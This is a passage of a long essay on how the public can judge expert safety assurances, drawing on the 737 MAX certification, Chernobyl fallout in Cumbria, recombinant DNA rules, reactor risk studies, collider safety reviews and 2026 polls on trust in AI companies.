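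Fire insurers took a similar approach to electricity. In 1894, with insurers' backing, the engineer William Henry Merrill opened a small laboratory in Chicago to test electrical equipment, and it became Underwriters Laboratories in 1901. A shopper could see whether a lamp worked but not whether its insulation would catch fire after a year of use. The insurers wanted accurate tests because they would have to pay for many of those fires.

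The laboratory came to earn its income from the manufacturers whose products it tested, which is the auditee-pays model. One plausible reason it did not end up like the 1838 inspectors is that insurers and local inspectors kept asking for its label and had no use for a lenient one, so manufacturers could not make the label more valuable by persuading the laboratory to give it to dangerous products. Another plausible reason is that the laboratory tested so many ordinary products that people would have noticed repeated failures. Fire statistics offer only weak support for this explanation, because wiring rules, building methods and fire brigades also changed.

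### How the FAA came to rely on Boeing

An airline passenger can see even less of what affects her safety than a steamboat passenger could. She relies on her airline and her national regulator. For an American-built aircraft, that regulator has usually relied heavily on the FAA, which certifies that the design meets safety rules. The FAA relies on employees of the manufacturer.

These employees, called authorized representatives, work for Boeing but have the FAA's permission to check on its behalf whether parts of the design comply with its rules. One reason for the arrangement is that a regulator can rarely employ as many specialists as a manufacturer. After the two 737 MAX crashes, the FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities, to examine how it had certified the aircraft's flight controls. The panel's report,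 *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), notes that most aviation authorities delegate work in this way, and that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays involved.

The FAA also had a good track record. At the time of the review, US airlines had suffered one passenger fatality in more than ten years. Foreign regulators who deferred to the FAA relied on the kind of evidence that Goldman recommends to novices.

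The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft first certified in 1967. Its larger engines sat in a different position than on the previous version and made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. A sensor on the side of the plane measured the plane's angle to the oncoming air. If the angle was too steep, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

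The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep climb, the software would push the nose down during normal flight. When the pilots pulled it back up, the software could push it down again. Pilots could stop this with two switches that cut power to the part of the tail that MCAS moved, but they first had to work out what was happening.

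### What Boeing's representatives did not pass on

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the fullest account of what people knew before the crashes. Democratic staff wrote it, using interviews and an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Republicans on the committee called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the international reviewers the FAA had appointed agreed with the Democrats on important points. They found that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and could not independently assess Boeing's plans for certifying it.

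In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. At least four authorized representatives knew about the test, but the House Committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, or that Boeing was required to do so.

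In June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They warned in their meeting notes that emphasising it as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed with the plan. Another representative asked in 2015 whether the failure of one sensor could cause trouble, and in 2016 a representative raised further concerns after a test flight. Colleagues at Boeing discounted those concerns, and the FAA did not hear about them.

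Boeing had a large financial reason to keep training simple. If the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737, Boeing would owe Southwest Airlines at least $1 million for each MAX it delivered. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more, so the bill might have approached $400 million.

On 30 March 2016, Boeing managers approved a change that made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House Committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

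People inside Boeing also relied on colleagues for things they had not checked. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the redesign. He later said he had relied on his engineers and had not known that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had responded so slowly. A passenger who trusted the FAA's certificate was therefore relying on a chain of people, several of whom lacked information they needed.

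Some representatives also felt unable to act independently. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Boeing paid their salaries and managed their careers, even when they were acting for the FAA.

The House Committee accepts that not all of these failures to disclose broke FAA rules. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with regulations. They may have been right, but the international reviewers pointed out that rules cannot anticipate every way complex systems might interact. A plane can therefore comply with every rule and still be unsafe. Passengers treated the FAA's certificate, which was good evidence of compliance, as evidence of safety.

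### The crashes and the three days in March

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use. They landed safely, but the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log. The next day, a different crew flew the same plane. MCAS pushed its nose down more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

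Both Lion Air pilots had more than 4,000 hours on Boeing 737s, but Boeing had not told them that MCAS existed. Boeing also knew that a warning meant to alert pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of these planes. Some commentators nonetheless blamed the airline and its pilots, and Lion Air did have a poor safety record.

In November the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual that told crews how to respond to unwanted movements of the tail, but it let the planes keep flying. A draft review dated 8 February 2019, by the FAA office that oversees Boeing, found that the company had complied with the rules on MCAS. On 10 March an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The two crashes killed 346 people, not counting a diver who died during the search for victims of the first.

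The FAA said on 11 March that it did not yet have data to justify any action. By the next day, regulators in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Singapore and several other countries had grounded the plane. That evening the FAA repeated that it had found no basis to ground it, and added that no other authority had given it data that would warrant action.

The other regulators probably knew little about the cause of the second crash that the FAA did not. But two crashes of a new model within five months were already strong evidence that it was less safe than average. The international reviewers give a worldwide average of one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million airline flights. If the 737 MAX had made half a million flights, a round figure chosen for illustration, a model of average safety would have had less than a 2% chance of two fatal crashes. Both planes had also gone down within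 minutes of take-off, and passengers could see most of this evidence for themselves.

Grounding a safe plane for a week would be expensive for airlines and inconvenient for passengers, but leaving a dangerous one in service could kill hundreds more people. A regulator therefore did not need to be sure that the plane was dangerous before grounding it.

However, passengers could not treat each grounding as independent evidence that the plane was unsafe. The regulators had seen much the same news, and some may have acted because others had. Their earlier acceptance of the plane had also provided little independent support for the FAA's judgement, to the extent that they had simply relied on it.

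On the morning of 13 March, Boeing showed the FAA that the flight traces from the two crashes looked alike, and reported that a part found at the Ethiopian site was in a position consistent with MCAS having been active. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX at 3 p.m. that day. Its officials could say that they had waited for evidence and acted as soon as they got it, but much of the world had already grounded the plane without waiting for them, and much of their evidence had come from Boeing, the plane's manufacturer.

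### What changed afterwards

The FAA had more outsiders examine the redesigned MCAS than had examined the original. It appointed an independent team of specialists to evaluate the redesign, according to its *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). The new version compares both sensors and does not keep pushing the nose down. When the FAA let the plane fly again in November 2020, it required the simulator training that Boeing had worked to avoid.

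A month later Congress changed the law. Manufacturers must now disclose critical safety information to the FAA, such as changes to systems like MCAS. The law also gave the FAA more control over who may act on its behalf and penalises managers who interfere with their work, although these people are still employees of the manufacturers.

After the 737 Max crashes, foreign regulators no longer simply relied on the FAA's judgment. The European regulator carried out its own review and approved the plane in January 2021, two months after the FAA. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* had earlier described an international review of the plane's approval as a blow to the FAA's long-standing primacy. Separate reviews cost money and repeat work, but they can provide some of the independent evidence that was missing before the crashes.

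Boeing still had safety problems after the certification reforms. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight, though nobody died. Investigators found that the bolts meant to hold it were missing when the plane left the factory. The problem lay in manufacturing rather than the flight controls, so even passengers who had followed the MCAS investigation closely would have had little warning of it.

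### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

At Boeing, experts failed to pass on what they knew. In Cumbria, in north-west England, experts relied on sound knowledge that did not apply there, and people without scientific training knew things that would have helped the experts.

The Chernobyl nuclear reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. About a week later, heavy rain brought radioactive caesium down on the Cumbrian hills, where farmers graze sheep. In early May the government said the fallout posed no risk to health in Britain. On 20 June it banned farmers in parts of the county from moving or slaughtering their sheep. Officials expected the ban to last about three weeks.

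The forecast had a reasonable basis. Sheep get rid of caesium within weeks if they stop eating it, and scientists expected the grass to become clean quickly. In clay soils, caesium binds to the minerals and plant roots take up little of it. But in the acid, peaty soils of the Cumbrian hills, the caesium stayed available to plants, so sheep kept eating it in new grass. In July the government extended the ban indefinitely. The restricted area shrank, but a few Cumbrian farms remained under controls until 2012.

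The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed affected farmers and described their views in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992). He argued that they had good reasons to doubt the scientists, some of which came from knowing their own land and animals. He rejected the idea that they distrusted the scientists because they did not understand science.

The farmers had seen the scientists make a confident forecast and then replace it with another. They also watched officials measure the radioactivity of individual sheep. One farmer described how fewer sheep were over the limit when an official measured them again. The farmers knew from their work that weather, grass and animals vary, and they were suspicious of people who gave exact answers about such things.

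Some of the official advice was impractical. When scientists suggested keeping sheep on the cleaner grass in the valleys, farmers replied that there was not enough of it and that they needed it for winter feed. One expert suggested feeding the sheep straw, which farmers said hill sheep would hardly eat. Scientists also fenced sheep into small plots to test whether spreading a clay mineral on the ground would reduce how much caesium they took in. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the hills would not thrive in pens and that this would spoil the results. According to Wynne, the scientists later abandoned the experiment for that reason, without acknowledging that the farmers had been right.

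The farmers were most suspicious of Sellafield, a nuclear site on the Cumbrian coast. In 1957, when the site was called Windscale, a reactor there had caught fire and released radioactive material, and the government had kept important details secret for decades. Some of the worst-affected farms were near the site, and the farmers wondered whether the hills had been contaminated long before Chernobyl.

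Scientists answered that Chernobyl caesium had a recognisable mix of two radioactive forms, caesium-134 and caesium-137. Caesium-134 decays much faster, so old fallout contains very little of it. Wynne reports that, according to later measurements, only about half the caesium came from Chernobyl and the rest came from older sources, including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire. This supports the farmers' belief that officials had given them too simple an explanation. It does not show that Sellafield caused the restrictions, and rain is a good explanation for why the hills got so much of the Chernobyl fallout.

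The farmers continued to rely on the scientists they doubted because they could not sell their sheep without an official measurement. Wynne warns against mistaking such cooperation for trust. An observer could not have told whether a farmer who brought his flock to be measured believed the result or just needed the paperwork.

### Whether the farmers were experts

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), Harry Collins and Robert Evans agreed that the scientists should have listened to the farmers, but they rejected the lesson many readers drew from Wynne, that ordinary people in general have a kind of "lay expertise". The farmers were specialists in hill sheep without formal qualifications, and Collins and Evans thought their experience entitled them to a hearing on technical questions. Someone living in a Cumbrian town had no such experience, so she had no special claim to be heard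 on how sheep graze, though she had as much right as anyone to a say in the political decisions.

They also distinguished being able to contribute to a field from being able to talk competently with people who work in it. The scientists had not learned enough about hill farming to discuss it properly with farmers. If they had, or if someone who understood both fields had helped them, they could have used the farmers' knowledge without becoming farmers.

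Wynne replied in 2003 that Collins and Evans had missed much of his argument. They assumed the technical question was already clearly defined and asked who was qualified to answer it, while he asked who had defined it. Officials asked when the caesium would fall below a limit. The farmers also wanted to know whether the government had been honest about Sellafield, and how they would survive if they could not sell their lambs in the autumn.

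Collins and Evans give better guidance than Wynne on whom to believe about sheep. The farmers were right about pens and pasture because they had years of feedback on both. They had no such feedback on how caesium behaves in peat, and the evidence does not show that they could have corrected the forecast themselves. Wynne better explains why a correct forecast might not have restored their trust, since it would have left their questions about Sellafield unanswered.

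The same distinction could matter to a hospital buying an AI model. Its nurses may know that tired staff will accept the model's summaries without reading the original records. They cannot tell from this whether the model is misaligned, but if they report it, a safety claim that assumes staff check carefully becomes less believable.

### What the cases have in common

People's trust followed visible failures, often regardless of how reliable the experts were. The world accepted the FAA's certificate for the 737 MAX in September 2018 but not the following March, though the FAA had been no more reliable a judge of the plane in September. Steamboat passengers had the opposite problem, because they heard about more explosions while their journeys were becoming safer. To judge how much trust was justified, they would have needed to know the number of miles travelled as well as the number of deaths.

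In all three cases, some people had early warnings but could not make those responsible listen. Boeing's representatives had doubts about MCAS, farmers objected to the experiments, and the Franklin Institute had explained important facts about boilers years before most engineers heard of them. An outsider judging an authority could therefore ask what happens to employees or critics who report a problem. This is often easier to find out than whether the authority's technical judgement is correct. For example, readers needed no knowledge of aerodynamics to understand the Boeing survey, although the public saw it only after the crashes.

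Regaining trust also depended on checks that people outside the authority could see. Onlookers at a pressure test could see whether the boiler burst. Foreign regulators could examine the redesigned MCAS themselves. Farmers in Cumbria could check each new forecast against whether they were allowed to sell their sheep. Because AI catastrophes are rare, waiting for a visible failure would be a terrible way to find out whom to trust.

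However, these are well-known cases, and people tend to investigate an authority after something has gone wrong. Regulators delegated much of the certification work to manufacturers for the 737 MAX, but they have also done so for aircraft with excellent safety records, so the MAX alone can't show that delegation leads to disaster. To measure the danger, researchers would need to compare many certifications with more and less delegation, including those that drew little attention.

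Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The 2015 question about a single sensor stands out because investigators knew what had caused the crashes when they searched Boeing's records. The same records may contain hundreds of similar questions about parts that never failed. Without knowing how many there are, we cannot tell how alarming that question should have seemed at the time.

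Wynne's interviews have a similar limitation, because the farmers spoke to him after the forecast had failed, and some may have remembered being more sceptical at the start than they were. The steamboat study is stronger evidence because it counts explosions and miles travelled in every year from 1825 to 1860, including the years without a famous disaster. But it measures how safe the boats were, and passengers may have trusted them much more or much less than their safety justified.

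## Expert assurances about accidents with no track record: recombinant DNA, reactors and colliders

Steamboats exploded often enough that anyone with the figures could see whether inspection was working. Since the 1970s, experts have also had to give assurances about accidents that had never happened, such as an epidemic of engineered bacteria, a radioactive disaster at an American power station, or a physics experiment that destroys the Earth. A catastrophe caused by advanced AI has never happened either.

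In these cases novices lack the guide that Goldman thought most promising, the expert's track record. The experts may have an excellent record on related questions. Particle physicists, for example, had correctly predicted the results of many collisions before anyone asked them whether a collision could be dangerous. But a physicist could get every ordinary prediction right and still be wrong about an event that happens once in a billion collisions.

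Years without an accident are weak evidence of safety too. By 1975, American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting their fuel (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A government study put the chance of a meltdown at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. If that was right, the chance of getting through 200 reactor-years without a meltdown was 99%, but if the true figure was 1 in 1,000, twenty times worse, the chance was still 82%. By Bayes' rule, the clean record raised the odds of the safer figure over the more dangerous one by a factor of only 1.2. If an accident would kill everyone, nobody would survive to find out that the assurance was wrong.

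### The Cambridge citizens' board

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy this recombinant DNA in bacteria. Some worried about what they might create, and in July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues published a letter asking scientists to put off two kinds of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes both kinds. One would give bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have, and the other would link genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria copy.

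Scientists who ask colleagues to stop their own research are easier to believe than scientists who say it is safe, because they lose something by speaking up. But the scientists who met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 mostly discussed how recombinant DNA research should continue, not whether it should. Biomedical researchers then made up most of the committee that drafted rules for the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH published the rules in June 1976, setting four levels of laboratory containment, from P1 to P4, the strictest.

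Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and several of its biologists objected. The city council held two crowded hearings, on 23 June and 7 July 1976. *Current Opinion*, published by Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists who had raised the alarm, reports that the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. Scheffler's history *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025) describes the moratorium as covering all recombinant DNA work. The council also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise it.

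The city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of members in a letter of 6 August (City of Cambridge, 1976). He had rejected a board of scientists because scientists were the ones who disagreed, and he doubted he could find any who knew the subject and were still undecided. He had also rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. Instead he picked residents from different walks of life, including a public health nurse, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board of directors, a structural engineer, a businessman who had been mayor, and an infectious disease doctor. He also picked the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, whom Scheffler describes as aligned with Science for the People, so he had not kept the camps out entirely.

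Sullivan asked the board only whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. Members received the NIH rules and a large amount of material from both sides. They could hire consultants, ask to see laboratory designs, and request reports from the safety committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Scheffler writes that they heard the dispute as a kind of citizens' court and borrowed a standard from criminal trials, requiring the research to be safe "beyond all reasonable doubt".

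In January 1977 the board recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH rules, with extra restrictions and health monitoring for the researchers. The council made the recommendations law on 7 February and banned P4 work. According to the National Library of Medicine, Cambridge also required safety training and put representatives of laboratory technicians on the universities' safety committees.

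The board judged the precautions, which was more manageable than proving the research safe beyond all reasonable doubt. Nobody had done that, and the board could not have done it by listening to scientists argue. A nurse or an engineer can see, without knowing the probability of an epidemic, that technicians who handle the bacteria every day should have a say in the rules and that somebody should notice if they fall ill.

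The Harvard Crimson reported in January 1977 that the biologists George Wald and Matthew Meselson, who were on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board. But the Nobel laureate David Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that Cambridge had forbidden research the NIH would have allowed. Some Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere until their own was ready.

The epidemic that some residents feared has not happened, but this doesn't show whether the board was wise or the extra precautions were unnecessary. We have better evidence about the fear that local rules would drive science away. When the biotechnology company Biogen chose a site in 1980, it preferred Cambridge partly because the city had already fought over its rules, while nearby towns might still do so. Greater Boston now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies, and ninety of its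 communities had their own rules by 2024. Biogen also badly wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, so the rules don't deserve much credit for the cluster, but they evidently did not prevent it.

### The Rasmussen study and Three Mile Island

The Cambridge board never had to estimate the probability of an accident, but the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had been trying to do so since the 1950s. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how widely the estimates varied. A 1957 report estimated that a major accident could kill 3,400 people, and the commission relied on a poll of experts to put the chance at around one in a million per reactor-year. In the mid-1960s a contractor working from limited operating data could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. Another estimate for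 the same project ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion. The commission did not publish the results, which together would have shown that nobody knew how likely a major accident was.

In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to direct a much larger study, often called WASH-1400. About 60 people worked on it for three years at a cost of about $4 million. They had no record of disasters to count, so they used records of how often parts such as valves failed. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens if each safety system then works or doesn't. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of a safety system to the broken valves and human errors that could cause it. Engineers could then multiply the probabilities along each path to estimate how likely it was.

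Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire that disables both, the chance of losing both pumps rises to about 11 in 10,000. An analyst who forgets the fire will underestimate the risk by a factor of about eleven, even if every figure for the pumps is right.

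The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) came out in October 1975, after the new commission had taken over as regulator. Its executive summary set reactor accidents beside more familiar dangers:

| Event in the United States | Estimated chance per year |
|---|---|
| The core of a given reactor melts | 1 in 20,000 |
| An accident at one of 100 reactors soon kills 1,000 or more people | 1 in 1,000,000 |
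| A meteorite kills 1,000 or more people | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A reactor accident kills a given person living near a plant | 1 in 5,000,000,000 |
| A motor accident kills a given person | 1 in 4,000 |

The summary left it to "a broader segment of society" to decide whether these risks were acceptable. The regulator's press release, however, praised the report as "a soundly based and impressive work".

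The meteorite comparison counted only people who would die soon after a reactor accident. Elsewhere, the summary described an accident with a chance of one in a million per reactor-year that would cause 170 extra cancers a year, or about 5,000 if that rate lasted for thirty years. With 100 reactors, the chance of such an accident would be 1 in 10,000 a year, a hundred times that of the meteorite. A careful reader with no training in engineering could have worked this out, but most people heard only the meteorite comparison.

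Morris Udall, chair of the House committee that dealt with nuclear power, wrote to the regulator about his misgivings, and in 1977 it appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group reported in September 1978. It could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but it believed the study had "greatly understated" the margins of error. Rasmussen's team had claimed that its probabilities were right to within a factor of about five. The reviewers thought there was often too little data to support this. They also thought that the team had been unable to quantify failures with a common cause, such as the fire in the example above, and that some of the statistics were questionable. They found that the team had ignored or evaded some good criticisms of its draft, and that the executive summary described the report poorly.

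The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) accepted these findings in a policy statement dated 18 January. It withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. The same day it told its staff to send out the study only with the Lewis report and the new statement (Chilk, 1979). But it continued to support the study's method, which the Lewis group had praised.

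The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* gave television viewers a simpler story. It said that the government had admitted some of its reassurance was unfounded, and that this had given opponents of nuclear energy a psychological boost. The admission was real, but the reviewers had found that the study overstated the certainty of its risk estimates, not that reactors were more dangerous than it estimated. The regulator might have avoided this confusion by publishing wider margins of error in 1975.

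On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the policy statement, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American commercial plants had by then run for about 440 reactor-years, according to a figure the regulator's chairman gave Congress the month before (Hendrie, 1979). The chance of a core melt in that time was about 2% at the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and about 10% at the top of its stated margin of error. One accident can't prove the estimate wrong, but such an accident would be more likely if the Lewis group was right about the margins.

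The accident also improved the study's reputation. According to Wellock, the study had identified key weaknesses that led to Three Mile Island, and it is now the founding document of its field. Engineers could use it to find a plant's weak points even if its estimate of total risk, the part the public had mainly heard about, was unreliable.

### Whether a collider could destroy the Earth

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together. That July *Scientific American* printed a letter asking whether the collider might make a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but mentioned another possibility that he also considered "not plausible". *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) describes the press attention that followed.

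Wilczek's other possibility was a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the two kinds of quark in ordinary atoms. Strangelets would be dangerous only if several unlikely things were all true. They would have to be stable enough to last, carry a negative charge, form in RHIC's collisions, and survive slowing down in ordinary matter. Such a strangelet might then attract nuclei and convert them until the whole Earth was strange matter.

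Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to report on the danger. They finished by the end of September, and their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* concluded that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" the disasters and that there was no reason to delay. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out that a delay could have benefited CERN, a rival laboratory near Geneva. The laboratory that wanted to run the machine had chosen its own reviewers, which is a reason to look more closely at their argument but doesn't make them wrong.

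Part of the argument is easy to follow. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for about 4.5 billion years, and some of these collisions resemble the ones in a collider. If such collisions produced deadly strangelets, the Moon would have turned into strange matter long ago.

Cosmic rays hitting the Moon are an imperfect test of collider safety because the debris moves at a different speed. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, the debris keeps moving and may pass through the Moon without reacting, whereas debris from two beams meeting head-on in a collider can be almost at rest. A second group of physicists, Arnon Dar and colleagues, therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other in space. Any slow strangelets from those collisions would eventually end up inside new stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see the explosions. From the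 number of exploding stars they observe, the group calculated that the chance of RHIC quickly destroying the Earth was below 2 in 100 million over ten years.

CERN published its own safety reviews of the more powerful Large Hadron Collider in 2003 and 2008. The second, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), confirmed that the collisions "present no danger". But the argument about black holes had changed. In 1999 Wilczek had given reasons why colliders could not make them, and advances in string theory later undermined those reasons. Physicists then argued that any tiny black hole would evaporate at once, though nobody had observed this. By 2008 they had added that if cosmic rays could make stable black holes that would swallow the Earth quickly, such black holes would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

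To their credit, the physicists kept looking for better arguments, and their conclusion held each time the argument changed. But a member of the public who was completely convinced by the 1999 argument about black holes would have been relying on reasoning that physicists later gave up.

### Who decided what risk was acceptable

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003), himself a physicist, objected to how physicists and administrators had decided that the calculated limits on RHIC's risk were low enough. He did not claim that RHIC was dangerous, and he accepted that there were good arguments that the risk was small or zero.

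With about 6 billion people in the world, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone amounts to 120 expected deaths. Kent thought that nobody would have authorised the experiment if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He also compared the risk with British policy on nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the chance of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million a year. For a disaster that kills everyone to have no more expected deaths than that, its chance must be below about 1 in 1,000 trillion a year.

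The Brookhaven reviewers had been far less strict. In the first version of their report, they calculated that, on cautious assumptions, the Moon's survival still allowed a risk of about 1 in 10,000, and they called this "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the phrase after Kent criticised it, and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original version.

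Kent's figure of 120 deaths is an upper limit, based on a risk of 2 in 100 million that the evidence from the stars could not rule out. The true risk could have been zero, and the Brookhaven reviewers thought the laws of physics made the experiment safe even without evidence from the Moon. Kent's figure therefore shows only that the astronomical evidence was not enough by itself. Some of the officials involved discussed another defence, that a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk of a giant asteroid. Kent replied that people do not normally accept an avoidable danger because an unavoidable one is larger.

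His criticism of the procedure is harder to answer. He wanted the public and experts with no stake in an experiment to decide well in advance how much risk was acceptable. If physicists calculate a limit on the risk first and then call it comfortable, they have not tested the experiment against any standard, and a layperson can notice this without understanding the physics.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

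In 2015 Kent corrected his own paper. He had miscopied one of Brookhaven's figures, which doubled his estimate of the risk, and the error had stood in the published version for years. It did not change his conclusion, but it shows that careful people can make mistakes even in papers about global catastrophe.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that when a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, that figure assumes the report's argument is sound. The public needs an estimate that also accounts for the chance that the argument is flawed.

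Either the argument is sound or it is flawed, so a disaster must happen in one of these two situations, and we can add their probabilities. The probability that the argument is sound and the disaster happens is the chance that it is sound, times the risk if it is sound. The same reasoning applies if it is flawed. Therefore:

total risk = (risk if sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if flawed × chance that it is flawed)

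Suppose the argued risk is one in a billion, there is a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, and the risk given a flaw is also one in a thousand. Then:

total risk = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Out of a billion such reports, about 999 million would be sound and would be followed by about one disaster in total. The other million would be flawed and would be followed by a thousand disasters.

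Making the report's number smaller hardly changes the total risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the CERN reviewers, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. If we use that figure instead of one in a billion, the total is still one in a million, because almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

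A one in a thousand chance of a flaw in a safety argument is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Particle physicists may be more careful, but the calculation by Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step adds up to 0.3%. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in its safety case. It had treated the Earth's survival as stronger evidence than it is, because nobody would be alive to notice if the Earth had not survived. After correcting for this, they still found a risk of under one in a trillion a year.

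The weakest part of the calculation is the risk given a flaw. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it is, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

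A flawed argument can have a true conclusion. If Dar and colleagues had miscounted the exploding stars, strangelets would be no more likely to exist. A physicist could reasonably say that one in a thousand is far too high for a strangelet accident, since many other things would still have to go wrong. It is less obviously too high for a reactor accident, because everyone agrees that the fuel can melt. But the physicist's lower number is also a judgement, and he would have to defend it with a further argument that might also contain a mistake.

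So the public can't use the formula to work out how dangerous a collider is, but it is useful for finding out what would make an assurance stronger. Suppose a second argument, independent of the first, also has a one in a thousand chance of a flaw. The chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and if the risk in that case is one in a thousand, the total risk falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. The 2008 safety case on black holes worked roughly like this, since it included the argument from dense stars in case black holes did not evaporate. How much that helped depends on how independent the arguments were. Kent had warned that the astronomical evidence used for RHIC also relied on some theoretical assumptions, so a mistake in the theory could have weakened both halves of the safety case at once.

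## What surveys show about whom people trust on AI

Pollsters have asked Americans many questions about AI, and the answers are mostly wary, but many of the questions are not about trust. In a poll that the Associated Press and the research centre NORC released in October 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Someone who thinks schools and employers need longer to adapt could give that answer and still trust every AI company.

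### AI companies

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released on 30 September 2026, 45% of adults said they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% said "not so much", and 3% said they had a lot.

Other pollsters asked about different aspects of the companies' conduct. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll about preventing harm, and WHIO's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* reports a CNN poll about whether companies look after their users. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports a consultancy's poll about which of eight companies voters trusted most to develop AI responsibly.

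| Pollster | Dates and sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September 2026, US adults | 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September 2026, 1,277 US adults | 73% worry that companies have not gone far enough to prevent serious harm |
| CNN | 7–31 May 2026, 2,480 US adults | 69% trust companies "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for their users |
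| Veleonis and co/efficient | 2–4 May 2026, 1,566 registered voters | 59% chose none of the companies or were unsure |

The first three percentages are similar, but they come from different questions, so the change from 69% in May to 74% in September doesn't show a trend. A company could do what is best for its users and still neglect a risk to everyone else. None of these pollsters asked whether people would believe a particular safety claim, such as Anthropic's rating of its misalignment risk as "low".

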